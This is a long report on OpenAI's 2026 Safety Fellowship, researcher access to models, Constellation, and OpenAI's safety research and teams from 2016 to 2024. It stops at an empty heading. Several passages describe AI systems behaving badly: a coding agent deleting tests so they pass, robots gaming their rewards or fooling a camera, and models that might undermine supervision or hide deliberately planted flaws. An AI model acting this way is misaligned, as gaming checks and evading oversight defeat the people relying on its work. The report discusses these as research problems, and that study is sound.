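# The OpenAI Safety Fellowship: origins, terms, rivals and first months

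## What the fellowship is and the terms used to describe it

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a program in which OpenAI pays people from outside its staff to study how to make advanced AI systems safe. OpenAI (2026) opened applications on April 6, 2026 for a term running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. It invited researchers, engineers and practitioners to apply, including people from social science, cybersecurity and privacy as well as computer science. Fellows work with mentors from OpenAI, which expects each of them to finish a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They receive a monthly stipend and computing resources, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI called the program a pilot and announced dates for only one cohort.

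### Alignment, safety research and frontier labs

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. No test fails any more, but the program is still broken. This is a failure of alignment rather than ability because the agent could have repaired the program.

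Safety research includes alignment, but it also covers harm from AI systems that do exactly what a user asks, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's network. OpenAI's priority areas for the fellowship include both alignment and misuse. One is agentic oversight, the supervision of AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and another is "high-severity misuse domains". A third is safety evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something harmful or tends to do it. These are measured separately because a model may be able to write working malware and still refuse nearly every request for it.

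A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The term doesn't cover university groups that train small models for research or firms that build products on OpenAI's models. Frontier labs own the models that safety researchers most want to examine, so outsiders need a lab's consent to study them closely.

### Money and roles

A stipend covers a fellow's living expenses, while compute support is money or credit reserved for running and training AI models. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a separate five-month program in Berkeley, offers a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing to each fellow who does experimental work. The computing budget is larger because a single experiment can require sending a model tens of thousands of prompts or retraining it several times. OpenAI promised its own fellows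 API credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models, "and other resources as appropriate". A fellow who wants to rent machines and run another developer's model would depend on those other resources, because the credits only cover OpenAI's models.

In this report, a fellow does research for a fixed period on a stipend and is not an employee of the lab that funds the work. Past Astra fellows, for example, carried out an independent evaluation of a model called Kimi 2.5, according to Constellation. An employee draws a salary and works on the lab's own systems. Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, whom Constellation lists as mentors from OpenAI, are employees.

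A grant holder receives money for a project and does the work from an existing post, usually at a university. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes an ordinary case, in which a team under two professors received $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and stronger. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy.

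An outside assessor checks a lab's own safety claims or safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5, 2026. Some assessors work inside a lab for a time with agreed access. Assessors and fellows may use the same skills, but an assessor has to reach a verdict on a particular lab's claims, while a fellow can write a good paper without considering whether the lab that paid for it keeps its promises.

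### Four levels of access

What a researcher can learn about a model depends heavily on their level of access to it. The levels are listed here from shallowest to deepest.

API access lets a researcher send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a paying customer can. (An API, or application programming interface, is a connection that lets one program use another.) This is enough to measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions when the user presents the request as fiction. The researcher sends several hundred such requests and counts how many the model answers. Without access, the researcher would have to rely on the lab's figure.

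The customer's version of a model is not the best one for testing, though. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a commercial model can hide its capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave results statistically weak. Labs sometimes also give outside evaluators a model before its release, a version without refusals, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. The paper classes all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator still can't see the model's inner workings.

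The next level is permission to fine-tune, or retrain, a model through the API. The customer uploads examples of the behavior it wants, the lab trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the copy. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the lab. A researcher with this access can test how many harmful examples it takes to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, which can't be tested by prompting alone because prompts don't change the weights.

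OpenAI is withdrawing this level from its customers in three steps, according to *Deprecations*, its running list of products being retired. Organizations that had never retrained a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, a month after the fellowship was announced. Those that had not used a retrained model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. From January 6, 2027, thirty days before the fellowship ends, the remaining customers cannot start new training. The notice makes no exception for researchers, so a fellow whose project depends on retraining an OpenAI model would need to work through an organization that still qualifies or get a special arrangement from OpenAI.

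API access also lasts only as long as the lab keeps a model in service. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it will remove the original GPT-5 and the older o3 from the API on December 11, 2026, eight weeks before the fellowship ends. A fellow who took measurements on GPT-5 in October could not repeat them in January through the ordinary API. Charnock and colleagues list lasting access to the same model as one of the conditions for independent replication.

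An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Researchers who run one on their own machines can record its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, and look for patterns in them. For example, they can check whether anything inside the model marks a statement as false while the model presents it as true. They can't do this through a retraining API, which returns text but not activations. The drawback of open-weight models is that they usually aren't the models the lab sells. OpenAI released two in August 2025, under the name gpt-oss, and fellows can freely study their internals. But researchers can't tell from the open weights alone whether a finding also holds for the models behind ChatGPT.

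Internal access covers what a lab does not release: unreleased models, training records, internal tools and staff discussions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes much of this as "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code, logs and organizational documents. A researcher needs internal access to learn whether a model did well on a safety test because its developers had trained it on the same questions, since the training records that would show this do not come with downloaded weights. Under the announced terms, OpenAI's fellows have the first level of access to OpenAI's closed models and, like anyone else, can use open-weight models.

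Labs have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Charnock and colleagues mention leaks of trade secrets, misuse by evaluators and the staff time that supervision takes. Even limited access can reveal information about a model. Some APIs return log-probabilities, figures for how likely the model rated each possible next word, and outsiders have used these to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think labs can probably manage such risks with technical safeguards, contracts and practices from other industries.

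Papers on this subject often classify access as white-, grey- or black-box, but they define these terms differently. Charnock and colleagues use grey-box for partial access to a model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box for full access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for the access of a business that runs another company's model, which has the logs, the prompts and the record of what an AI agent did, but none of the internals. An investigator with grey-box access under one definition may have nothing that the other covers, so it is safer to specify what a person can access.

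Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it and the time available to study it. Fellows have more than twenty weeks, which is unusually long, although they work with models that the public can already use. Their longest category for time, by comparison, begins at 20 business days. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

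### Constellation

Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation, a research center in downtown Berkeley. The center belongs to the Constellation Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe from advanced AI. Its stated concerns are loss of human control over AI, events that kill very large numbers of people, and lasting authoritarian rule. The institute places people in AI safety jobs, helps founders start organizations and existing ones grow, and brings people in the field together. It acts more as a host and organizer than as a laboratory, and most of the researchers in the building work for other organizations.

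Constellation has a budget of about $20 million a year, about 30 employees and 60,000 square feet of space, according to its April 2026 job notice, *Director of Business Operations* (2026). The notice names one funder, Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That support goes back at least to June 2023, when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records a $3 million grant for a Berkeley office used by people from roughly 20 organizations. Two other Open Philanthropy entries, *Constellation general support* and *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses*, add $3.2 million and $16.75 million, the latter partly for residencies and fellowships. The three entries total just under $23 million.

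Constellation's figures for how many people use the center vary by page and perhaps by date. The April notice gives a figure of 250 people working there each day. *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, another Constellation notice, gives a figure of over 200 a week, from nonprofits, universities, industry and government. The board includes Nate Thomas, who co-founded Constellation and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, and Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI. Meghna Mann was president in April, and Constellation has since listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive.

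Constellation helps to run the fellowship as well as providing desks. Applicants sent their questions to an address at Constellation, and its research programs team supports the OpenAI fellowship alongside Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, a similar scheme at a rival lab. On the Astra page, Constellation describes the labs' fellowships as run "in collaboration with Constellation". OpenAI's fellows therefore have colleagues who do not depend on OpenAI for their pay. However, one nonprofit, with one main funder, now helps to run several of the programs through which newcomers enter the field. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it pays Constellation for the work.

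### Timeline

OpenAI's involvement in safety research began a decade before the fellowship, and its recent history affected how people received the news. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement appeared on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Both teams are in the table.

| Date | Event |
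|---|---|
| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of practical research problems |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy grants $3 million for Constellation's office |
| July 2023 | OpenAI forms its superalignment team, to study the control of AI systems much more intelligent than people |
| December 2023 | OpenAI offers $10 million in grants to outside researchers on the same subject |
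| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its AGI-readiness team, which advised on preparing for AI of human ability or beyond |
| April 6, 2026 | OpenAI announces the Safety Fellowship and opens applications |
| May 3, 2026 | Applications close |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI begins to withdraw retraining through its API |
| July 25, 2026 | OpenAI's deadline for notifying successful applicants |
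| September 14, 2026 | The fellowship's term begins |
| October 22, 2026 | METR publishes an account of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents |
| December 11, 2026 | The original GPT-5 and the older o3 leave OpenAI's API |
| January 6, 2027 | Retraining through the API ends for remaining customers |
| February 5, 2027 | The fellowship's term ends |

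## OpenAI's safety research and early programs for outsiders, 2016 to mid-2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab. In 2016 one of its researchers helped write a widely used list of safety problems, and in 2018 the lab began paying newcomers to learn AI research. For most of this period, the programs for newcomers had little to do with OpenAI's safety work. They trained people for AI research in general, while OpenAI's staff worked on safety, often with colleagues from other labs.

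### Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design. The paper examined what could go wrong with a robot that cleans an office, whereas much of the earlier public discussion had been about superintelligent machines.

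Two of the problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. The coding agent that deletes its tests is another example of reward hacking.

A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designers know what they want but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object. The remaining two problems concern learning. Safe exploration requires the robot to try out ways to mop without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. If the robot is robust to distributional shift, habits it learned in an office won't cause harm on a factory floor.

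The paper suggested lines of research and showed why the obvious fixes fail. For example, if designers penalized the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot would also try to stop people from changing the room. They could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do harm.

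Only one of the paper's six authors, John Schulman, was at OpenAI. Three were at Google Brain and two were at universities. Two of the others soon joined OpenAI, Dario Amodei in mid-2016 and Paul Christiano by the following year. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's list and its cleaning robot, but adds a 2022 survey that widened the subject to include monitoring and the safety of the larger systems around a model. Scalable oversight became the main theme at OpenAI in the few years after the paper.

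### Learning a reward from human comparisons (2017)

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and this is hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper by OpenAI and Google's lab DeepMind, replaced the written rule with people's choices between short video clips. Three processes run at the same time:

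1. The agent acts in a simulated world and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the judgments so far. The agent then trains on the new predictions.

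The reward model never sees a score, only choices, so the method needs a formula that connects the two. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however clear the difference is.

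With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although the researchers ran each human-feedback test only once. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score because people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead.

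The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they noticed the trick, which a person judging work too complex to follow might miss. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues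 concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

### AI safety via debate (2018)

Comparing AI behaviors only helps if a person can tell which is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AI agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

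In the paper's example, two agents debate where to go on vacation, the first arguing for Alaska and the second for Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first agent points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every fact about either place, because each agent has a reason to bring up the fact that hurts its opponent most.

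The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Suppose the judge can only do calculations of manageable length. If an AI system offers an answer with evidence, the judge can settle questions it couldn't work out alone, those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A debate adds a second agent who argues against the first. If each makes one statement, the first agent's answer stands if it can make a statement that the judge would still accept after any reply. With more rounds, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

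Counting prime numbers shows how this works. One agent states how many primes a huge range contains and how many are in its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which half is wrong. The agents then split that half in the same way. Twenty rounds reduce a range of about a million numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

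The only full experiment used images of handwritten digits. The researchers assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Both saw the image and named a digit, then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit in advance and keep to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

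The pixel experiment is limited evidence for debates in words, where a debater can make up facts. The liar in the experiment could choose which pixels to show but couldn't show a false one. The researchers also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal games, they found it very hard to lie successfully.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate might fail because people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. A debater who opens with a popular falsehood might then be impossible to beat. The judge might also fail to understand the debate at all, for example if it depended on one step in a proof thousands of pages long. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing better judges or training them.

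All three authors later left OpenAI, and much of the later work on debate took place elsewhere. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote while at Google DeepMind, fixed two weaknesses in the original theory. That version could require the honest debater to do an impossibly long calculation, and it only worked for AI systems that don't behave randomly. Under the new rules, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power.

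*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines how a company might use debate to argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The argument requires that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Buhl lists research problems that remain open, so debate was still a proposal after seven years. Work has continued on the theory, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), and on the human judges, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

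### InstructGPT (2022)

Human comparisons had a much larger effect on products. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Given a question, it might continue with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors:

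1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model practiced on about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

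The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers helped GPT-3 by putting sample answers in its prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, so the result shows that people found the small model more useful for those customers' tasks, not that it knew more.

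The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no fewer, and when asked to be toxic it produced far more. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

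"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) specified whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The contractors who rated the model's answers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

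The retraining used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training had needed. It also improved the product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to adopt it, and a close variant went into ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper includes the caveat that improving current models doesn't directly address the problems of supervising systems more capable than people. The superalignment team later took up those problems.

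### Scholars, Fellows and the Residency

OpenAI ran three programs for newcomers in these years, and none of them had safety as its purpose. The table compares their terms.

| Program | Pay | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, 2018 and 2019 | $7,500 a month | 3 months | Self-study and a project |
| Scholars, early 2020 | $8,500 a month | 4 months | Self-study and a project |
| Scholars, from October 2020 | $10,000 a month | 6 months | Self-study and a project |
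| Fellows, from 2018 | Similar to a selective Bay Area software internship | 6 months | Two months of courses, then research in an OpenAI team |
| Residency, from April 2022 | An employee's salary | 6 months | An OpenAI team's current projects |

The Scholars program was for people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. OpenAI (2018) wanted it to make the field more diverse and hoped some scholars would join the company. Each scholar received $25,000 in cloud computing credits and at least an hour of video mentoring a week. In return, scholars wrote a weekly blog post and published the code of a final project. They could work from home, and they had to know Python and some mathematics but didn't need to know machine learning. OpenAI received more than 700 applications for the eight places in 2018. The next year it had 550 applicants for eight places and added a guaranteed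 job interview.

Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer in the first class, called the program "truly self-driven" and "quite unstructured" in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018), and wrote that nearly everyone had planned to cover too much. She valued the mentoring and thought the summer worthwhile, but wanted more help finding a job in the field. All eight members of her class finished a project, and OpenAI reported that all were going on to work or teach in machine learning.

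Scholars worked on safety only if they chose to. The 2020 projects included interpreting game-playing models and predicting epileptic seizures. OpenAI (2021) listed AI safety and summarization from human feedback among the topics of the last, nine-member class. Two of the 2020 scholars, Pamela Mishkin and Katarina Slama, later co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

The Fellows program was closer to a long job trial. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) announced up to six places for people without a formal background in AI and gave priority to those who could join OpenAI afterward. The suggested topics were robotics, generative models and systems in which several agents learn together. *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* (Hall, 2018) reported that all six members of the first class had written or contributed to papers and that OpenAI had hired "a number" of them. One, Sam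 McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI hired all six members of the second class (OpenAI, 2019), partly because the program favored people who were ready to take a job. OpenAI also published part of the fellows' curriculum as a free course, *Spinning Up in Deep RL*.

The Residency replaced both programs in 2022. OpenAI dropped the taught curriculum, put residents on its teams' current projects and described the program as a path to a full-time job. It had a research track for scientists from other fields and a separate track for software engineers. By OpenAI's count, the earlier programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. Jonathan Ward, a former scholar and fellow, was returning to join the alignment team.

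The Residency continued after mid-2023. Fortune (2025) described it as a way to hire talented people for less than experienced AI researchers cost, and a 2026 advertisement listed a salary of $220,000. Residents work inside OpenAI as employees, and the 2018 fellows worked inside its research teams. Unlike the older programs, the 2026 Safety Fellowship has a safety purpose, but it doesn't offer the same internal access.

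### The departures that led to Anthropic

OpenAI announced on December 29, 2020, that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving (OpenAI, 2020). He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. The announcement mentioned no disagreement. It quoted Amodei telling his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, and chief executive Sam Altman saying that OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger". The group founded Anthropic in 2021.

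Amodei was blunter in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, quoted by Business Today (2026). He asked "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them. By then he was running Anthropic, a direct competitor, and had a commercial interest in presenting it as the safer company.

The fullest account is a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They report that the split was partly over safety and partly over power, credit and trust. In 2017 Amodei considered quitting after OpenAI's leaders discussed selling artificial general intelligence to governments, including those of Russia and China. In 2018 he agreed to stay if two other leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were not in charge. He then learned that Altman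 had told those two they could fire Altman if he did badly. Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project and complained that Altman played down Amodei's contributions.

Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market, and he put OpenAI in the market group. His sister Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees left at about the same time as he did.

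OpenAI lost several of its leading safety researchers in these months. Christiano also left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a separate nonprofit. Schulman stayed. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, joined OpenAI and helped lead the team behind InstructGPT. Anthropic later started the Anthropic Fellows Program.

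## Safety teams formed and dissolved at OpenAI, July 2023 to March 2026

After the Anthropic group left, OpenAI set up new teams to deal with the risks of advanced AI. It closed three of them between May 2024 and February 2026. Their work differed a good deal, and only Superalignment did technical research on alignment. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most kinds of work.

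| Team | Period | Led by | Work | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | The chief economist's group and other teams |
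| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Defining and promoting OpenAI's mission | Other teams |

### Superalignment's plan

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on how to supervise AI systems far more capable than people, a problem that InstructGPT had left open. Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, brought in the existing alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company.

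In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two leaders gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They would count these problems as solved only if their evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI could then use large amounts of computing power to run it at scale, and it would help to align more capable systems. The plan had three parts:

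1. **Training.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't.
2. **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **Stress testing.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

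The third part addresses a problem with the other two, which is that a search for bad behavior may find nothing either because the model is safe or because the search is poor. Researchers might train a model to hide a flaw in every tenth program it writes. They would know the flaw is there, so a search that missed it would have failed.

The plan depends heavily on the first automated researcher. People must check that system themselves before relying on its work, and a fault they miss could carry over into the systems it helps align. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged in a footnote that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

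### What the 20 percent pledge covered

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was less than the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that many people later remembered. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 a few years later, the pledge would still have been for 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

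A person familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20% figure (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. OpenAI pledged it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, but expected many other teams to contribute. It described its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate from the new team's. A reader could reasonably conclude that most of the computing power would go to the Superalignment team and none to the safety of current models.

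### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without dragging it down to the supervisor's level. People would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman AI system. No such system existed in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues put a small model in the place of the people. They published the results in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The basic procedure was as follows:

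1. Train a small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the large one the flawed labels had recovered. If W is the small model's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the large model trained on its labels, and C is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers, then

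performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large one can reach 90%. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half the gap. A score of 60% would mean it had only learned to copy the small model.

The models ranged from about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, up to GPT-4. On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The researchers favored the explanation that GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed in its original training, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

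The researchers raised the figure to nearly 80% by rewarding the large model during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the labels. This made the model less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The basic method did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's products, where it recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles it recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. The preference result suggests that simply scaling up InstructGPT's method would waste much of a superhuman model's ability.

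Burns and colleagues described two ways the experiment might be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so might learn to repeat them, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human writing about tasks like those in the tests, but people can't write a similar body of text about tasks that no person can do.

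In the paper's experiment, a small model supplied training labels for a large one. The experiment didn't test whether the small model could restrain a large model that was trying to deceive it, so Kahn overstated the work by describing it as getting a weaker model to "control" a stronger one.

### Fast Grants

In the same month, OpenAI announced a $10 million program with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to fund work on these problems outside the company. The announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, did not specify how much each side was paying. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million.

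Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The fellowship is the closest forerunner of the 2026 Safety Fellowship. Like the 2026 program, it paid individuals outside OpenAI to do safety research and funded living costs separately from computing. But it was open only to graduate students, lasted more than twice as long, and provided money for computing, whereas the 2026 program offers mainly credit for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's announcement of the student fellowship didn't mention mentors or a shared workplace.

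OpenAI suggested research on weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One suggested goal was an "AI lie detector". Other topics included honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them a reply within four weeks of the deadline. Like the 2018 Scholars program, the grants were partly meant to bring in newcomers, but they were for safety research.

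### The end of Superalignment

As a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and gave him the news. After the staff rebelled and Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, he no longer helped direct the team, which had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

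Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

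Four days after those posts, Kahn reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team had all told him it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

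The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, which would fit Sutskever's loss of influence. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, with good reason, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity (shares already earned) from former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

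Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told *The New Yorker* that its share was 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, in a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the pledge, which was a share of OpenAI's July 2023 total. Still, spreading the pledge evenly at 5% a year would have given the team more than this unless OpenAI's total compute had more than doubled since then.

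### OpenAI's replies

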